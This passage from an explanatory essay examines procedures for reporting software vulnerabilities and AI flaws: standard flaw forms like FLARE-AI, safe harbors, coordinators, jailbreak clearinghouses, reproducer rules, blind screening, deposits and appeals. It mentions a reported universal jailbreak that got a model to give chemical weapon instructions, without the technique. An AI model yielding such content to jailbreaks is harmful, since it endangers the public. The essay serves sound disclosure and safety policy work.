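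An investigation is an even more ambiguous sign that officials believe a warning. Casar demanded logs because he was not satisfied with Anthropic's account of events. Officials can open an inquiry because they believe a warning, because they doubt a company's reassurances, or because the possible harm is large enough to justify checking a claim they consider unlikely. The number of inquiries therefore does not show how many warnings officials believed.

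## Whether reporting procedures can put the evidence before the sender

Casar asked for Anthropic's logs because he could not check what had happened from the company's account. Someone who reports a flaw, by contrast, usually has the evidence, but the vendor decides whether to look at it. Researchers and vendors have proposed several procedures to make that decision depend more on the evidence and less on the sender. Some are already in use, but controlled trials of them are very rare.

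### A standard report for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for a standard AI flaw report, legal protection for researchers, and a shared body that passes reports to every company affected.

In the form Longpre and Appel describe, the reporter names the system, gives the time of the failure, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, identifies the policy it violates, and adds tags that help the vendor set priorities. The form should help outsiders most, because a security professional would include most of this anyway, while a teacher who has seen a chatbot give dangerous advice probably wouldn't. It could get more of the outsiders' reports read and make them easier to believe.

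People who defend filtering would expect the benefit of report forms to fade, because AI can fill in every field whether or not anything failed. The AI-involved reports that Liu and colleagues studied were more complete than others but not clearly more valid. If the vendor judges reports by whether they are in scope, a perfectly completed form will only help it reject a jailbreak report sooner.

Some of the same researchers have since built a version of the form, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, which ranged from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI. Developers told the researchers that they need to know which version of a model failed, whether the person reached it through a website or another company's product, and where that person was. Most of the forms had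 no specific fields for these details.

The new tool, FLARE-AI, requires six answers and offers up to 30 fields, showing only the ones relevant to the case. Security researchers tried prototypes on real flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed the confusing terms and missing options the researchers pointed out. This probably made the form easier to use, but the designers have not yet measured whether it speeds up triage or gets more flaws fixed.

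### Legal protection and a shared coordinator

A safe harbor matters before uptake begins, because a researcher who fears a lawsuit may send nothing. Longpre and Appel want vendors to promise not to take legal action without evidence that the researcher broke the vendor's rules. Anthropic's promise is weaker, since the company alone decides what counts as good faith. NTIA's survey suggests that many researchers worry about legal action, but there seems to be no study of whether reports increase after a vendor adopts a safe harbor. Even if they do, the promise gives an analyst no new reason to believe a report and the company no new reason to fix the flaw.

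The case for a shared coordinator is that one flaw often affects many companies' models. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling out forms to notify a dozen organizations could take a day or more. They designed FLARE-AI to send one report to all of them. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts at CERT/CC, one possible recipient, will review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure to the affected vendors.

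That review is important because a tool that makes reporting easier also makes it easier to spread bad reports. Suppose an invalid report takes each recipient an hour to assess. If the reporter sends it to 12 vendors, the vendors will spend a total of 12 hours on it. If CERT/CC assesses it first and rejects it, the total is one hour. But if CERT/CC wrongly rejects a sound report, none of the 12 vendors will hear about the flaw unless the reporter contacts them directly.

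The Trojan Source researchers thought that CERT/CC's involvement made their report more credible, which is some evidence that a coordinator helps. But 10 of the 19 vendors they contacted did not commit to a patch, which fits the view that vendors' interests shape their response. FLARE-AI launched in July 2026 as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

### Jailbreak reports and an independent clearinghouse

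Jailbreaks need a separate proposal because most bug bounties exclude them. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

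His co-author, Adam Gleave, runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers before release. Gleave's experience is different. The companies listen, but they dispute how severe the flaws are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix. This fits the view that interests matter more than credibility, since FAR.AI's standing gets companies to read its reports but doesn't ensure that they act on them. This is only one organization's account, though, and an unknown researcher might not even get a reply.

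Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to accept jailbreak reports year-round and publish the rules it uses to grade them. They would also limit nondisclosure agreements. Researchers could then describe their findings in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and could warn governments and other affected developers sooner.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports, grade jailbreaks of every company's models by the same standard, notify all affected developers at once and pay reporters from a fund that developers support. It would also publish how often each model's safeguards fail and how long fixes take.

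The clearinghouse would take the grading of severity away from companies that have a reason to understate it. It could also put pressure on a slow developer, though it couldn't order a fix. The sender's identity would still matter, because the clearinghouse would check who people were before accepting their reports. That is a sensible precaution with information about weapons, but it could deter some of the outsiders the proposal is meant to help.

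How much these procedures would help depends partly on how easily developers can fix jailbreaks. Google has argued that fixes require long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree and say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, one good report could protect many people, but if Google is right, developers could receive far more reports without making their models much safer.

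Developers had adopted only parts of the proposal by August 2026. Anthropic had opened a program for reporting jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone could submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement and could tell other affected vendors, but the program didn't pay. Anthropic had also worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale for such jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic still required researchers to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement for their bounty programs on chemical and biological weapons.

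Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's openness about cyber jailbreaks to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. That explanation would also support the view that a vendor's interests determine what it does.

### Requiring a working reproducer

A vendor can require every reporter to show the failure happening. GitHub's *Raising the bar* announced in May 2026 that reports must include a working demonstration of a real security impact, whatever tools the reporter used. The blockchain project Ethereum has a similar rule on its bug bounty form, and its staff discard reports that lack a clear demonstration without replying.

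This remedy mainly affects the second step, belief. It should appeal to people who worry about lost reports, because a stranger with a working demonstration doesn't need a reputation. It should also appeal to people who want a filter, because guessers will often fail to produce a working demonstration. But somebody at the vendor still has to run the code, since AI can write a demonstration that doesn't work.

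The requirement can also exclude real flaws. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a case in which the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys. Triage staff closed reports as "informative" because they wanted proof that GitGuardian could only have obtained by carrying out an actual attack.

For an intermittent AI flaw, a reproducer should include how many times the reporter tried and how often the flaw appeared. Suppose a reporter says that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 6 of 20 attempts. If an analyst tries ten times and never sees it, then probably either the claim is wrong or something has changed, because a flaw with a 30% rate would fail to appear in ten attempts only about 3% of the time (0.7^10).

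GitHub's announcement gives no results, and there seems to be no controlled trial of a reproducer rule. The rule also does not help when the vendor disputes that it is responsible for the risk. GitHub says that many of the reports it rejects are well written and technically accurate but describe risks that it expects users to manage.

### Fifty-three reports that followed the researchers' own advice

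Liu and colleagues tried out their advice to reporters by submitting 53 reports of bugs found by AI. Each report named the affected component and the tested version, and gave the smallest input that caused the failure, the commands to run it and the resulting error trace. The researchers reran every reproducer on the latest version of the software, reviewed the findings internally, disclosed the use of AI and had a person answer the maintainers' questions.

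Maintainers accepted 37 of the 53 reports, or 69.8%. Liu and colleagues compare this with 25.5% in their wider data, a figure that apparently refers to the 396 AI-discovered reports. Both percentages count undecided reports as not accepted, so it helps to separate getting a verdict from getting a favorable one:

$$\text{accepted} = \text{share with a verdict} \times \text{share of verdicts that were favorable}$$

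| | Share with a verdict | Share of verdicts that were favorable | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' 53 reports | 74% | 95% | 69.8% |
| 396 AI-discovered reports | 38% | 68% | 25.5% |

Much of the advantage came from getting verdicts more often. If the 53 reports had received verdicts at the lower rate of 38%, and maintainers had still accepted 95% of the reports they ruled on, only about 36% of the 53 would have been accepted.

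The two groups differed in more than how the reporters wrote and checked their reports, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The researchers found all their bugs by fuzzing, which is feeding a program many unusual inputs until one makes it fail. In the wider data, only 4% of the AI-discovered reports came from fuzzing, and over half came from reading source code. A crash that a maintainer can trigger with a single file is quicker to check than an argument about code, which could explain some of the extra verdicts.

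It is less clear that fuzzing explains the higher share of favorable verdicts. Across all reports with a verdict, maintainers confirmed 73% of those from fuzzing and 79% of those from reading code. The internal review may have mattered more, because it was designed to catch mistaken findings before a maintainer saw them. Such a review is part of the advice, but the acceptance rate doesn't include the work of checking findings that the team then dropped. The researchers also knew they would publish the results, so they had more reason than most reporters to check carefully and follow up.

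A fair test could take a set of verified findings and randomly choose which to submit in the recommended format. This would isolate the effect of the format without sending maintainers unverified reports.

Although the researchers prepared well, maintainers rejected two of the 53 reports, one because they didn't think the problem was worth fixing.

### Hiding the reporter's name

A vendor could hide the reporter's name until an analyst has reached a first verdict. No published trial seems to have tested this with vulnerability reports or AI flaws. The nearest evidence comes from peer review, where seeing an author's name can change reviewers' judgments but did not make them more accurate in the two experiments that measured accuracy. An analyst who has read a report might therefore judge it about as accurately without the reporter's name.

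Names are more useful for deciding what to read first. A platform could let a reporter's record affect a report's place in the queue, then hide both the name and the record from the analyst who assesses it. This would still save most of the time that filtering saves, and newcomers' reports would be assessed more fairly once an analyst reached them. With an AI triage agent, the vendor would only have to remove the reporter's name and any account of their past discoveries before submitting the text.

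Anonymous reporting protects people who fear retaliation, but an analyst may distrust someone who won't give a name, and an anonymous reporter can't build up a track record. Only 3 of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey allow anonymous reports. FLARE-AI itself doesn't require a name.

A vendor could test blind screening cheaply by hiding the sender's name on a random half of incoming reports and later retesting a sample of the rejected ones. If analysts are dismissing sound reports from strangers, hiding the name should reduce those mistakes. If strangers' reports are just weaker, it should barely affect accuracy. If scope and interests decide the outcome, it shouldn't change which flaws get fixed.

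### Limits and deposits for newcomers

Many programs have instead given more weight to the sender's record. GitHub set a minimum HackerOne Signal for its public bounty and created a permanent invitation-only program for proven researchers (*Next chapter*, 2026). Since July 27, it has offered members of that program $20,000 for a high-severity vulnerability and everyone else $5,000. Members also get faster responses. A newcomer can qualify with one critical finding or seven low-severity ones.

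Other programs ask reporters for a deposit. The bounty platform Cantina requires one on some bounties, such as $100, paid in cryptocurrency, according to its *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*.

| Program | What a newcomer faces |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Up to four reports before they need a good enough record |
| Immunefi | One report every 24 hours until the first paid one |
| Node.js | No submissions through HackerOne, only contact through Slack |
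| Cantina | A deposit on some bounties, which the platform keeps for spam, low-effort reports or exaggerated severity |
| Ethereum | A nonrefundable cryptocurrency payment before submitting, even for experienced reporters |

These rules mostly affect the first step, because they determine whose reports anyone reads. HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* provides some support for limits. The 10% of researchers with the highest reputations on its platform found 80% of the valid vulnerabilities, while the bottom half sent nearly 60% of the invalid reports. But this evidence is partly circular, since HackerOne calculates reputation from the same kind of outcomes. A program that admitted only the top 10% would also lose about one valid report in five.

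A deposit could discourage guessing now that AI has removed the effort it used to take. In the earlier example of a $500 bounty, a report is worth $300 on average to someone with a real finding and $10 to someone who is guessing. If the platform requires a $100 deposit and keeps half of the guessers' deposits, a guess loses $40 on average. Genuine reporters still gain $295 on average even if the platform wrongly keeps 5% of their deposits.

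A deposit works only if staff can tell a careless report from an honest mistake. Cantina returns the deposit for a legitimate report that turns out to be invalid, but keeps it for a "low-effort" one. An analyst may have to judge effort from presentation, which brings back one of the cues the deposit was supposed to replace. The deposit also requires a cryptocurrency wallet, which a parent with a saved chatbot conversation is unlikely to have.

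Neither limits nor deposits seem to have been tested in a controlled trial. Node.js, one of the OpenJS Foundation's projects, has a new Signal requirement. The foundation's *OpenJS Security Update* (2026) calls the requirement critical, but the figure it cites is the number of invalid reports that arrived before the requirement was introduced.

Oyama and colleagues use a mathematical model to study when such barriers help the vendor. Each barrier burdens researchers but not attackers, who never use the platform. Researchers take part only if the expected payoff outweighs that burden, so a stricter rule leaves fewer people looking for severe vulnerabilities. The vendor saves money on triage and bounties, but attackers find more vulnerabilities before researchers do.

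In the model's main example, a stricter rule reduces the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. The vendor's total cost rises by 9% if reports cost nothing to process, but falls if they are expensive enough to process. In both cases, each remaining researcher's success rate rises, so a platform that looks only at individual results could believe the rule was working when it was leaving the vendor less safe.

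The model's numbers come from invented inputs. The model also leaves out the junk reports that the rules are meant to stop, so it understates the benefit of a barrier that mainly deters people who submit guesses. It assumes that attackers and researchers look for the same vulnerabilities, which may exaggerate the danger of losing researchers.

The paper also gives vendors a practical test. A rule has helped if

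$$\text{money saved} > \text{cost of one breach} \times \text{drop in valid severe reports}$$

because attackers can exploit at most the vulnerabilities that researchers no longer report. Suppose a rule saves a vendor $40,000 a year and costs it one severe report. If a breach would cost $30,000, the rule was worthwhile. If a breach would cost $1 million, the test can't settle the matter, since attackers may never find that vulnerability.

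### An appeal to a second reader

A vendor can also keep its first screening unchanged and let rejected reporters appeal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting an independent expert reassess a jailbreak against the developer's published rules. The developer's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would publish how often that happened.

Appeals can be an efficient way to find wrongly closed reports if people with sound reports are more likely to appeal. Suppose a vendor closes 100 reports, 5 of them sound. If 60% of the people with sound reports appeal and 10% of the others do, whoever reviews the appeals will get 12 or 13 reports, 3 of them sound. That is about one in four, compared with one in 20 among all the closed reports. If everyone has an AI write an appeal automatically, the proportion falls back to one in 20.

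Ideally, the second reader should not see the first verdict, because a reader who tends to copy it adds little information. An appeal would not help people who give up after one rejection, and newcomers are more likely to do so.

HackerOne and Cantina offer mediation, but there seem to be no published figures on how often it changes a decision, and no trials of independent appeals for AI flaws. Mindgard's objection to the closure of its Cursor report corrected a mistake about the evidence but did not get the vendor to act. That is roughly what people who emphasize the vendor's interests would expect.

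### When checking can replace trust

If an AI company announces that its model has found a weakness in a common type of encryption, it can publish the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each logical step. A reader who suspects the company of promoting its model can then accept the mathematics without trusting the company.

The proofs would not establish how much danger the weakness poses to systems in use. Most readers would have to rely on outside cryptographers to assess that, much as an analyst who has reproduced a vulnerability may still need help judging its impact.

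OpenAI expanded its monitoring of internal AI systems after METR, an outside evaluation group, reviewed it by invitation and reported gaps in October 2026.

Both kinds of checking depend on advantages that most independent reporters lack. Producing a formal proof takes expertise or a very capable model, and such proofs suit mathematical claims better than claims about how a chatbot behaves. METR had OpenAI's permission to look inside the company. A parent who reports a chatbot's dangerous advice has a saved conversation and needs someone at the vendor to spend time testing it.
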